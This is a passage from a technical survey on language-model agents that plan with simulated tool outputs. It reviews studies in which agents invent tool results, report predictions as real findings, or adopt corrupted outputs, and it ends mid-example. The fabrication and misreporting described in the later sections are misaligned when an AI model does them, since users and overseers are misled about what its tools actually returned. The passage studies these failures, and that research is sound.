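A planner that doesn't wait for real values can finish its plan with guesses, but the guesses then go to real tools. SPIRAL's experiments didn't test this step, because no tool ran in them. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), who had both worked on SPIRAL, had agents plan whole tasks on simulated outputs. A program then ran the plans on live servers, which offered their tools through the Model Context Protocol.

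### From a simulated plan to real calls

The procedure has a planning phase, in which no tool runs, and an execution phase, in which no simulator runs:

```
planning:   repeat: propose a call a, simulate its output ô,
                    add (a, ô) to the planning record
selection:  choose the best sequence of calls from the record
execution:  for each call a in the chosen plan:
                run the tool
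                if the call fails: revise the plan (optional) and go on
                otherwise: add (a, o) to the results
answer:     a model writes the answer from the results
```

The planner reads each simulated output before it proposes the next call, as a ReAct agent does with real outputs. The selection step, which can use a language model or a fixed rule, produces a list of calls with their arguments already filled in. Ganapavarapu and Patel turned off the revision step in their tests because it was expensive, so an unexpected real output could not change the calls that followed.

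The experiment compared two planning agents with an ordinary ReAct agent. ReAct-Plan-Exec builds one plan call by call, and SPIRAL-Exec uses SPIRAL's tree search. The simulator was gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.6, or AWM-4B, a small model trained on 1,000 synthetic tool environments. The 24 tasks came from the MCP-Bench benchmark. Eighteen combine tools from two servers, such as a museum's collection and Wikipedia, and six combine tools from three.

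### Whether invented values reached the tools

No step in this procedure replaces a simulated value with the real one. Suppose it ran the audio pipeline with the values that SPIRAL's prompts would produce, and the real Text-to-Speech tool named its file speech_0413.wav:

| Planned call | What the real tool does | Added to the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Speech on example.txt | creates speech_0413.wav | yes |
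| Audio-to-Audio on output.wav | reports a missing file | no |
| Automatic Speech Recognition on enhanced_output.wav | reports a missing file | no |
| Translation of "a talk about the user's project" | returns French text | yes |

The results contain two successful calls, and the model that writes the answer has a French translation of a phrase the simulator made up.

Ganapavarapu and Patel don't report how many arguments in the real calls came from simulated outputs, so it is unknown how often something like this happened, but the procedure would have allowed it. A simulated output could also be a summary of what the tool might return or an example of its structure, so in some cases the planner may have had no value to copy. The planner would then have had to invent an identifier or leave out the call that needed one.

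The danger probably varied between tasks. Six of the 24 use only tools for mathematics, scientific computing and unit conversion, whose outputs a model can often work out from the arguments. A museum task is harder if the planner must look up an object by its catalogue number, since a guessed number might belong to another object. The published scores don't separate these kinds of task.

### Better arguments but less complete answers

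OpenAI's o4-mini model scored each run on six measures. *Task fulfilment* is how much of the request the answer satisfies, and *grounding* is how well the tool outputs support the answer's claims. *Tool appropriateness* covers the choice of tools, and *parameter accuracy* covers their arguments. *Dependency awareness* is whether calls that depend on one another run in a suitable order. The last measure covers parallel calls and efficiency. The overall score is the average of the six.

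The table gives the scores in per cent, first with gpt-oss-120b as the planner and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Agent and simulator | Parameter accuracy | Task fulfilment | Dependency awareness | Overall | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no simulator | 31.3 / 52.4 | 46.8 / 66.6 | 40.5 / 59.2 | 36.1 / 56.6 | 7.04 / 29.78 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec, gpt-oss | 47.8 / 59.8 | 38.5 / 41.8 | 36.9 / 50.2 | 37.5 / 52.1 | 2.83 / 7.12 |
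| ReAct-Plan-Exec, Claude | 65.9 / 58.9 | 31.4 / 48.2 | 27.1 / 50.3 | 42.4 / 50.3 | 2.67 / 6.91 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec, AWM-4B | 40.4 / 62.4 | 33.7 / 41.6 | 29.6 / 46.0 | 36.4 / 49.3 | 2.25 / 7.91 |
| SPIRAL-Exec, gpt-oss | 61.0 / 48.6 | 32.8 / 46.1 | 33.6 / 41.5 | 44.8 / 38.7 | 2.42 / 1.92 |
| SPIRAL-Exec, Claude | 58.4 / 48.4 | 34.5 / 51.0 | 33.3 / 38.2 | 42.8 / 38.1 | 2.58 / 1.83 |
| SPIRAL-Exec, AWM-4B | 48.4 / 43.4 | 31.6 / 47.1 | 20.5 / 41.4 | 30.1 / 36.0 | 1.46 / 1.12 |

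With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, every agent that planned on simulated outputs had better parameter accuracy than the baseline, but worse task fulfilment and dependency awareness. The best of them, SPIRAL-Exec with gpt-oss as its simulator, beat the baseline by 8.7 points overall, 8 of which came from higher scores for tools and arguments. Its task fulfilment, which probably matters most to a user, was 14 points lower than the baseline's.

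With Claude as the planner, the baseline did best overall and led in task fulfilment by at least 15 points. SPIRAL-Exec fell from best to worst. Its answers scored 46 to 51% for fulfilment but about 33% for grounding, half the baseline's 67%, so they evidently included much that no tool had returned.

Ganapavarapu and Patel suggest that planning on simulated outputs can do little to improve task fulfilment and dependency awareness, because both depend on what happens during execution. This seems right for agents like ReWOO that can't revise their plans.

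The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated outputs, however. The planning agents use a simulator and commit to a whole plan, while the baseline does neither, and no agent in the experiment committed to a plan with placeholders. Otani and colleagues found that planners with placeholders lost little by writing the whole plan first, but those planners could write new steps after an error.

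### What the measures reward

Parameter accuracy can rise simply because a plan is short and has few dependent calls. If an agent ran only the first call of the audio pipeline, all its arguments would be correct.

Some of the plans were too short to do the whole task. Using every server once would take an average of 2.25 calls per task, since 18 tasks involve two servers and six involve three. With Claude as the planner, the SPIRAL-Exec agents averaged between 1.12 and 1.92 calls per task.

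A further measure, *Execution Quality*, favours short plans directly. If s is the percentage of calls that succeed and c is the average number of calls per task, then

Execution Quality = ½ [s + 100 × (c_max − c) / (c_max − c_min)]

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest averages among the agents compared. The agent with the most calls always gets zero for the second term, and the agent with the fewest gets 100. Ganapavarapu and Patel intend this as a penalty for repeated attempts, which cost time and money. But it penalises useful calls equally, and it leaves out the cost of simulation. With gpt-oss as the planner, the baseline used about 50,000 tokens per task and the other agents between 83,000 and 302,000.

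With Claude as the planner, adding Execution Quality to the overall score moved the best ReAct-Plan-Exec agent ahead of the baseline. The agent's score rose from 52.1% to 61.5%, while the baseline's fell from 56.6% to 52.9%. SPIRAL-Exec with AWM-4B made barely one call per task and had the lowest original score, 36.0%, but a perfect 100 for Execution Quality brought it within a point of the baseline.

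The success rate may also be misleading. All 12 combinations of planner and simulator have a rate of exactly 100%, compared with 77.7% and 83.7% for the baselines. The published algorithm leaves failed calls out of the results. If Ganapavarapu and Patel calculated the rate from those results, it would be 100% for any plan, including the audio plan in which half the calls failed. Even a correctly counted success shows only that the tool accepted the call, which it would also do if given another object's catalogue number.

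The averages may not all cover the same tasks, either. The paper gives each agent's total tokens and average per task, and dividing the total by the average gives the number of tasks. The result is 23 or 24 for the baselines and 24 for every SPIRAL-Exec agent. For ReAct-Plan-Exec, it is 8, 9 and 24 with gpt-oss as the planner, and 8, 11 and 11 with Claude.

The average numbers of calls support some of these counts. Averages of 6.91 and 7.91 fit 76 and 87 calls over 11 tasks, and no whole number of calls over 24 tasks would round to either. But 2.83 fits 24 tasks and not the 8 that the token figures imply, so there the token record may be incomplete while the scores cover every task. The paper doesn't explain the differences. The ReAct-Plan-Exec scores with Claude as the planner are therefore weak evidence, since at least two of the three probably come from fewer than half the tasks, and those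 tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

### Testing calls on simulated tools

A simulated output can be useful even if no real call uses its value. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment where a planner can try out its calls on simulated tools and correct mistakes before the real tools run.

Gecko first checks each call's arguments. Ordinary code checks for missing arguments, wrong types and values outside the permitted range, and a small language model checks for values that make no sense, such as "Seattle" where the tool expects a country. If the call passes, a simulator writes an output in the tool's documented format. Another prompt then updates a short description of the task's state. For example, if a call removes one of three apples from a cart, the updated description has two. When the planner finishes, a judge model turns the user's request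 into a checklist and compares it with the state and the calls. If anything is missing, the planner gets the judge's comments and retries from the same state, up to three times.

In one example, a user wants report.pdf moved into a new folder called temp inside a documents folder. The planner's first attempt fails because the filename has the wrong format. Its second passes the argument check, but the simulated state shows the new folder in the wrong place. The calls go to the real file system only after the third attempt, which is correct. The simulated outputs helped to find a mistake that was already visible in the calls, and the planner could correct it without any facts about the user's files.

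On a set of single calls, Gecko's checks accepted every correct argument and caught every error of form, but caught only 63 to 71% of errors of meaning, depending on the model. To test the judge, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared its verdicts on longer tasks with the outcomes from real tools. The judge recognised 91.3% of successes with simulated outputs and 96.7% with real ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures with either kind of output.

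Planners generally did better with Gecko's feedback. On version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of tool-calling tests, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 80.0% to 85.2%. However, Gemini's score on one set of simple calls fell by 1.7 points.

Removing parts of the system showed that the judge mattered most. On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 61% alone and 72% with Gecko. The score with Gecko fell to 70.5% without the argument checks, 68% without the description of the state, and 61.5% without the judge's comments. So simulated outputs and argument checks helped the planner very little unless another model used them to identify what was wrong.

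Gecko can still pass an invented value to a real tool, for example when a planner copies a simulated order number into a later call and the sequence passes the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulation errors can accumulate within a single turn. In multi-turn tasks, the real tools run at the end of each turn and restore the correct state.

Gecko handled the problem differently on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The agent can't see existing reservations or available flights until it looks them up, and simulated databases were too inaccurate to be useful. Gecko used the real tools for reading data and simulated only the tools that change it. This let the agent plan with real customer details and flight numbers, and test a cancellation without cancelling a real reservation.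 GPT-4o's average success rate across the two settings rose from 54.2% to 60.7%, and GPT-5's from 72.3% to 76.3%.

The improvement required extra computation. On the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 57% to 65%, while its token use tripled from about 80,000 to 238,000 per task. Real calls increased only from 6.7 to 7.8. Writing three complete attempts and choosing the best took 366,000 tokens and 13.8 real calls, and succeeded 58.5% of the time.

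### Predicting whether a call will work

An even simpler prediction is whether a call will succeed. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) describes DyMo, short for dynamics modelling, which trains a model to write a tool call and then predict the resulting state. The experiments used a small Cohere model, and the "state" was the message from BFCL's checking program, which begins with whether the call passed or failed. DyMo therefore doesn't predict a filename or a flight number, and the tests covered only single-turn requests.

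The training examples came from the logs of earlier BFCL tests, which include many failed calls. After supervised training, the model predicted the checker's verdict correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with about 71% for always giving the more common verdict. The model's own calls were correct only 72.8% of the time, so it was better at recognising a correct call than at writing one.

Guo and colleagues used this difference to choose between calls. The model writes several candidate calls, predicts how likely each is to pass, and submits the likeliest. After further training by reinforcement learning, its success rate on 683 test requests was 84.3% with one candidate, 87.7% with four and 88.4% with 64. Only the chosen call runs, so the method also suits payments and other calls that an agent can't undo.

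The model can also withhold a call if no candidate seems likely enough to pass. With a required probability of 0.92, about 94.5% of the calls it submitted were correct. It withheld a call on 23.8% of requests when it had one candidate and 13.3% when it had 64.

These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of withholding calls. With 64 candidates, about 82% of requests would get a correct call, 5% a wrong one and 13% none. If the model always submitted a call, about 88% would be correct and 12% wrong. Withholding therefore prevents slightly more wrong calls than correct ones, which is worthwhile for a bank transfer but not for a search that the agent could repeat.

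With one candidate, about half the calls that the model withheld would have worked. Guo and colleagues also found that it rejected many of its own correct calls. They suggest that its late training included too few failures, because most of its calls were correct by then, and that adding more failed examples would help.

*Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) predicts more than a verdict but uses the predictions only to choose a tool. It searches for the right tool in ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 tools. Searching by description is fast but can return a tool that won't work for the request, and trying every candidate would be slow.

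Their simulator is an eight-billion-parameter model that predicts four things about a call: the text of the response, its usefulness for the request, its risk of failure, and whether it will be instant, fast, slow or time out. To make the training data, one model invented arguments for each tool, and a sandbox recorded whether the calls succeeded and how long they took. The predictions guide a tree search like SPIRAL's, in which each option has the score

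score = V − λR + exploration bonus − βC

where V is the average predicted usefulness, R the average risk and C the average predicted cost. The constants λ and β set the size of the penalties, and a failed call counts as if it had used up the whole time budget.

In one example, a user uploads a film poster and asks who directed the film. A text search tool is the closest match by description, but the simulator predicts that it will fail because the call has no film title. It predicts that an image lookup tool will succeed and return *Dune* as the film and D. Villeneuve as the director. The simulator works only with text, so it could not have identified the film from the poster. This simulated answer is probably wrong, but Lookahead-R uses it only to choose the image tool, which is the right tool whatever film is on the poster.

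Predicting failures made a large difference in Wu and colleagues' test on 1,000 requests for a single tool. When they ran the search as if every call would succeed, the share of chosen tools that failed rose from 4.1% to 28.3%, and the success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. Shuffling the information about running times lowered the success rate only to 75.2%, but raised the average latency from 680 to 1,120 milliseconds.

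Lookahead-R's gains over other retrieval methods were small and uneven. Wu and colleagues score each ranked list of tools, giving more credit when the right tools are near the top. On the hardest requests, Lookahead-R scored 91.4 for its top five tools, compared with 90.2 for ToolGen. On requests for a single tool, it scored 89.8, below ToolGen's 92.7, although Wu and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. The share of tasks completed with the chosen tools was 77.4% for Lookahead-R and 75.8% for ToolGen. *Seer* (2026) applies a similar idea to research agents, comparing the predicted results of candidate calls before any real tool runs.

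### Training agents to write predictions

The systems described so far get their predictions from a separate prompt, model or training task. Another approach is to train the agent to describe what it expects to happen, as part of its own reasoning, before each action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes this from methods that use prediction only during training, to shape the model's weights.

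Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Internalizing the Future* (2026) that an agent can learn to write such predictions without learning to predict. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on examples in which each action follows a block of text containing the expected next steps, some keywords, a short analysis and a confidence level. The model then answered questions by searching Wikipedia and solved mathematics problems by running code.

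The model trained with prediction blocks put 99.9% of its search responses in the right format. But its average score on seven sets of search questions was 37.4%, compared with 38.2% for a model trained without the blocks. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 47.0% and 46.1%, respectively, and the two models then tied at 28.0% on mathematics. With two other base models, the prediction blocks changed the search scores by at most 0.3 points before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, one model scored 0.1 points higher with the blocks and the other scored 1.3 points lower.

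Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this the *format-capability gap*. They inferred it from the task scores and from reading examples, and did not directly measure how often the predictions came true. The scores alone could not establish the gap, since an agent might predict accurately and then misuse the prediction.

In one fairly convincing example, the user asks who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder. The model predicts with 100% confidence that it will search and that the results "will provide a direct answer". It has not yet searched for anything, but its next thought is that it isn't getting the right results.

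The prediction block also contains an odd remark that the current observation already holds the final answer. The way the training examples were made may explain this. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports that another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the predictions in those examples from recorded runs that included what happened next. DeepSeek could describe a successful search confidently because its input included the result, but the agent learned to write the same way without having the result.

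To close the gap, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added prediction blocks at an earlier stage, when the model was learning from 200 billion tokens of recorded agent runs. The later training on the same format then produced a search score of 41.8% instead of 37.4%. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, they also rewarded the model for accurate confidence. If q is the confidence it states and I is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

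I − (q − I)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.25 at 50% confidence and −1 at 100%, so the scoring favors lower stated confidence when an answer is likely to be wrong. The final search score was 50.6%, compared with 47.0% for the model that had seen prediction blocks only in later training.

A second reward, for keywords that appear later in the run, contributed little; the score was 50.1% without it. The keywords may have been too general to test a prediction. One training example uses "agent, target, biographical, fact, search", which would suit almost any question about a person.

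The improved model's predictions could still be wrong. For the chowder question, it made a more sensible plan than before, with a confidence of 90%. It planned to find a character's name and check it with a second search if the results were unclear. But it had changed the title to "Misty Murphy's Chowder" and expected to find the answer in television episode guides, whereas the line comes from a comic song of the 1890s.

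## When agents treat simulated results as real

A simulated output becomes a false report when an agent tells its user that a tool found something a model only predicted. Suppose a user asks whether Saturday evening will be dry enough to eat outdoors, and the agent plans with a simulated forecast. The simulator writes `Observation: tool_output = dry, 19°C`, and the program adds this line to the agent's context, where a real forecast would look the same. The planner then writes, "Since Saturday will be dry, I should book the terrace." Finally, the agent tells the user that the forecast for Saturday is dry. SPIRAL's plan for the car picture reached the answer "red" in a similar way.

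A program could label the forecast as simulated by storing each observation with its origin. But the planner's sentence about Saturday repeats the forecast without the label, so a model that later reads the sentence cannot tell from it that the forecast was simulated.

An agent can also make a false report without a simulator. In *spontaneous fabrication*, a model invents a tool's result although its instructions don't call for a prediction. The designer of a simulator knows which text the simulator produced, so a program can label that text or remove it before the agent answers. Fabricated results can't be identified this way, so finding them requires comparing the agent's answer with a log of the calls that actually ran. Most of the published rates are for fabrication.

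### Assumed outputs in fault diagnosis

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 reasoning failures of agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. One is "simulation or role confusion", defined as treating simulated or assumed tool outputs as factual evidence, so it covers both problems. Each agent received alerts from a system's monitoring and had tools for looking up the system's components and their connections. It had to name three possible causes, each with a location, a type of fault and the path by which the fault had spread. GPT-5 checked 3,073 runs for the 16 failures.

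Riddell and colleagues chart how often this failure occurs by model and workflow but do not give an overall rate. It is one of a group of procedural failures that were far more common in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 32 billion) than in the larger models.

When a run had this failure, the agent was less than a third as likely to give a path that existed in the system. Whether the agent was also less likely to name the right cause depended on its workflow. Agents that wrote a plan first and revised it later were less than 0.22 times as likely to name the right cause in runs with the failure as in runs without it. ReAct agents were at least 1.49 times as likely to name it in runs with the failure.

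These associations don't prove that the assumed outputs caused the wrong answers. Of the affected planning runs, 68.6% also had an execution error, such as reaching the step limit, compared with 7.4% of the affected ReAct runs. The better results under ReAct may also partly reflect which models made the mistake. The smaller Qwen model used its tools to explore the system in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs. On one of the two systems, its three guesses included a valid path only 2% of the time, compared with 73% for the much larger Llama 3.3. Yet Qwen named the right location and fault in 29% of cases, close to Llama 3.3's 31%. The alerts in the prompt were apparently enough to guess the cause, but the path depended on connections that the model could learn only from its tools.

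### Results from tools that never ran

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how often 13 agents stated a tool's result without running any tool. The tasks involved calendars, weather and medical records. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, between 6.5% and 18% for most of the others, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. These are lower bounds, because the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge found. The 13 models are well behind current ones.

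Much of the fabrication came from the program around the model. A ReAct agent has to stop after each call to wait for the real output, but Gurram's program set no *stop sequence*, a string that ends the model's turn. A model could therefore write a call and, in the same turn, give a final answer based on an output it had in effect simulated. The program checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs that executed no tool call.

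These rates depend on the program running the model as well as on the model itself. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this setup and in 93.5% of runs with its native function-calling interface, which separates tool calls from ordinary text.

Such answers are easy to accept. Three people graded 100 runs using short descriptions of the tasks, without seeing the correct values. In eight runs, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool, and most of the graders marked it correct. On another measure, simple text matching, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on one set of runs. It scored 5.6% on the same runs under Gurram's check, which compares the answer with the tool calls and their outputs.

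In a pilot, Gurram tested whether agents fabricate more when their tools are simulated. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference of 2.2 percentage points was within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance for treating the conditions as equivalent. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a larger gap between simulated runs (23.8%) and real ones (15%).

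The pilot can't show whether agents trust simulated outputs too much, because an agent that never calls a tool sees neither a simulated output nor a real one. Gurram also found that 23 of the 33 mismatched pairs differed in whether the model chose to call a tool, a choice it made before anything had run. Chance variation between runs could explain those differences.

Fabrication can be much more common when an agent loses its tools. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for a type of metal 3D printing that normally gets its predictions from specialised models. Without those tools, it wrote a fabricated tool call as text in 80.4% of runs. A neutral prompt removed the fake calls, but 90% of answers to requests for model outputs still gave invented numerical predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings, and none stated that no model was available. With an explicit instruction about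 the missing model, 80% of answers disclosed its absence, but 70% still gave estimates. A user could recognise those estimates as guesses, but the warning would be lost if a later step copied only the number.

### Measurements from Anthropic

Anthropic's published tests of its models include a broader measure called input hallucination. According to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a news story, it covers ignoring instructions, inventing the contents of files and pretending to have a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 84.8% on tests of missing capabilities and 93.8% on tests of missing context, compared with 61.8% and 80.8% for the best earlier models. Higher scores are better, but they can't be converted into a rate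 of fabricated tool results, because the measure also covers other behaviours.

According to the summary, earlier models often wrote both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had run, while Mythos Preview usually stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Users have also reported fabricated results in everyday work. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects complaints that Anthropic's coding agent reported output no tool had produced, in one case after some calls in a parallel batch were cancelled. Such complaints can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counts the runs that went well.

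In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The guide doesn't give the fabrication rate with or without the instruction.

### Outputs that look successful

Agents also invent values when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash handle requests, such as looking up a bank balance, with tools that always failed. They counted a response as false if it gave an unsupported value or made up a reason for withholding one. Overall, 14.1% of responses were false.

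The rate of false responses depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. When the output had the status "error", no response was false. When it had the status "ok" but no usable value, the rate was 3.5% for cut-off outputs, 23.3% for corrupted ones and 45.3% for those with the value replaced by the word "REDACTED".

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern with real files and databases. They introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents, and 17.3% of the runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The share was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when it denied access. In one run, the agent read half the rows of a sales file and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

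A simulated output shows even fewer signs of trouble than a partial one, because a simulator like SPIRAL's would normally return a complete sales table and no error. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole would have little reason to question a complete table of invented data.

Sethi and colleagues reduced false responses to 0.87% by adding a prompt instruction that made the model write a line, before answering, stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Instructions that only told the model to check the output left the rate at 4.5% to 6.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to giving the model a named alternative to answering. An agent that plans with a simulator could have a third option, SIMULATED, but the experiment didn't test this. The model would also need to know which outputs were simulated, whereas it can often recognise a failed retrieval from the text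 alone.

### Accurate simulations that lowered scores

If an agent does worse with a simulator, either the predictions were wrong or the agent used them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out wrong predictions for four interactive tasks by using a copy of the environment as the simulator. The agent could try an action in the copy and see the resulting state without changing the original.

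The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agents were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one condition, they weren't told about the simulator. In another, they could either simulate an action or take it at each step. The table gives average success rates and the share of tasks in which the agent simulated at least once, both as percentages.

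| Model | No simulator | Optional simulator | Tasks with a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 6.6 |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, but its average gain was one point. The usage rates imply 684 tasks, so one point is about seven tasks and could be due to chance. Llama 4 Maverick, which simulated in nearly every task, lost eight points. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate each action before taking it, the average score across models fell on all four tasks,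 and by more than when simulation was optional.

Since the copy gave accurate results, the agents must have lost these points for some reason other than simulator error. In the bound from Holt and colleagues, an exact copy makes δ zero. The only remaining losses come from the agent's description of its situation and from its planning, and a better simulator can't reduce either.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the cases in which the simulator had hurt performance. Many agents kept repeating the same actions or making new plans without acting on them. Others simulated unnecessarily, misread the result or lost track of the goal. Tasks with more simulations also tended to have lower success rates, although this may be because agents simulated more when they were already stuck.

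Agents often discounted the simulated result and became more confident in their original, wrong belief. Most of these cases did not involve mistaking a simulation for reality. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already preferred, which could confirm a guess but seldom revealed a better one. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several options and comparing them, as a tree search does automatically.

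Some of the loss may come from the rules of the experiment. In the published algorithm, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps. An agent that must simulate every action would have only about half its steps left for real moves, so it could run out even if it understood every result. The extra instructions in the prompt for agents with a simulator may also have contributed, since GPT-4o lost four points although it simulated in fewer than one task in five.

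Qian and colleagues also tested questions about images, for which a video model made predictions that could be wrong. Scores on these questions hardly changed, and GPT-5 never used the simulator.

None of the tasks was a chain of tool calls. In Sokoban, for example, a move changes a board the agent can already see, and the agent doesn't have to copy a filename or order number from one step into the next. The results show that accurate predictions can fail to help an agent that chooses when to simulate. They don't indicate how often this would happen in a system like SPIRAL, where a program controls when to simulate.

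### Wrong outputs that replaced right answers

Language models often accept a wrong answer from a tool even when they can answer correctly without it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, or a program for running code. After each real call, the experimenters changed the relevant part of the output. For example, a search for the German chancellor might name a former one, and a calculation might return a number between half and twice the correct one.

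The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the wrong content reached the final answer. The *override rate* is the same share, counting only questions the model answered correctly without a tool. The table gives the average percentages for plausible errors.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Document summaries | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Running code | 35.5 | 33.5 |

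All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving a corrupted search result. Newer models had the same weakness. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the wrong search results, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

Some models gave the wrong answer even when their reasoning mentioned the problem. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct number in 64% to 73%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used wrong content from searches or code included a warning to the user.

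In calculations, six models also adopted wrong numbers in 40.2% of runs when the numbers came from a tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The comparison isn't exact, because the conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools. For searches, the rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%. At least for calculations, then, a program that writes a guess where a tool's output belongs may make a model more likely to accept the guess than if it appeared elsewhere.

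Labels had a weaker effect. When a search result was labeled low-reliability and the prompt told the model to consider the label, average adoption across six models fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. A "simulated" label might work better, since it describes where the value came from, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

The experiment's override rates don't apply directly to simulated outputs, because the experimenters chose values that contradicted what the models had learned. A model that simulates its own search for the first animal in orbit would probably write Laika, which is correct. When it hasn't learned the answer, its guess won't conflict with anything it has learned, so it is less likely to detect an error than the models in the experiment were. A conflict is more likely when a smaller model writes the predictions, as in AOSpec, and the main model has learned the correct answer. The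 experiment suggests that the main model would often accept the wrong prediction anyway.

A false value can also mislead an agent even when the call succeeds. In another of Gurram's experiments, the program changed one argument of the agent's first call to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool then returned a proper result for the wrong city. In runs where every call was accepted, agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had solved without the change. Across all runs, such failures most often happened because the agent never repeated the call with the right value. A predicted order number that matches another real order could mislead an agent in the same way.

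## Checking simulated outputs against real ones

An agent with working tools can use a simulated output without trusting it. Like AOSpec, it can work from the guess while the real call runs and discard that work if the guess proves wrong. Computer processors have long worked ahead by carrying out instructions before it is certain that those instructions will be needed. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents.

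### Starting the next call early

In one test, a ReAct agent answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. While a search runs, a fast model predicts its result, and the agent writes its next call from the prediction. A program starts that call immediately. When the real result arrives, the agent reads it and writes its next call again. If the two calls are identical, the program uses the one already running. Otherwise, it starts the new one.

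The prediction never stays in the agent's context, and the test compares calls rather than outputs, so a false prediction can be harmless if the agent would have made the same call anyway. But the test is strict about wording, so "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" doesn't match "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list", although either search would work. With three predictions per search, the agent had the right next call ready up to 46% of the time.

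Ye and colleagues report a time saving for chess but not for this test. In chess, the slow step is a GPT-5 player reasoning at length about its move. The same model, with less reasoning, predicts that move so that the opponent can start thinking before the player finishes. With one predicted move, they found that 31.3% of turns had a correct prediction and games took 11.8% less time. With three, 54.7% of turns had a correct prediction and games took 19.5% less time.

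Even perfect predictions could cut the total time by at most half. After a correct prediction, the program makes no new one while it waits for the call it started early, so it can overlap only every other call.

### SpecHop's parallel threads

*SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) removed this limit by continuing to guess. Its agent answers questions that need several searches, or *hops*. At each hop, the agent writes a sub-question, searches, reads the documents and writes a short sub-answer. The simulator, usually a small language model, answers the sub-question from memory in at most 16 tokens. It predicts only what the agent would learn from the search, which is much easier than predicting the web pages' text.

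One of their prompts includes a question about which film's director was born earlier, *Face of a Fugitive* or *Cage of Gold*. Suppose the simulator knows the first director but not his year of birth. SpecHop runs several *threads*, each a separate continuation of the same task:

1. Thread A searches for the director of *Face of a Fugitive*. The simulator guesses Paul Wendkos.
2. Thread B continues from that guess and searches for Wendkos's year of birth. The simulator guesses 1920.
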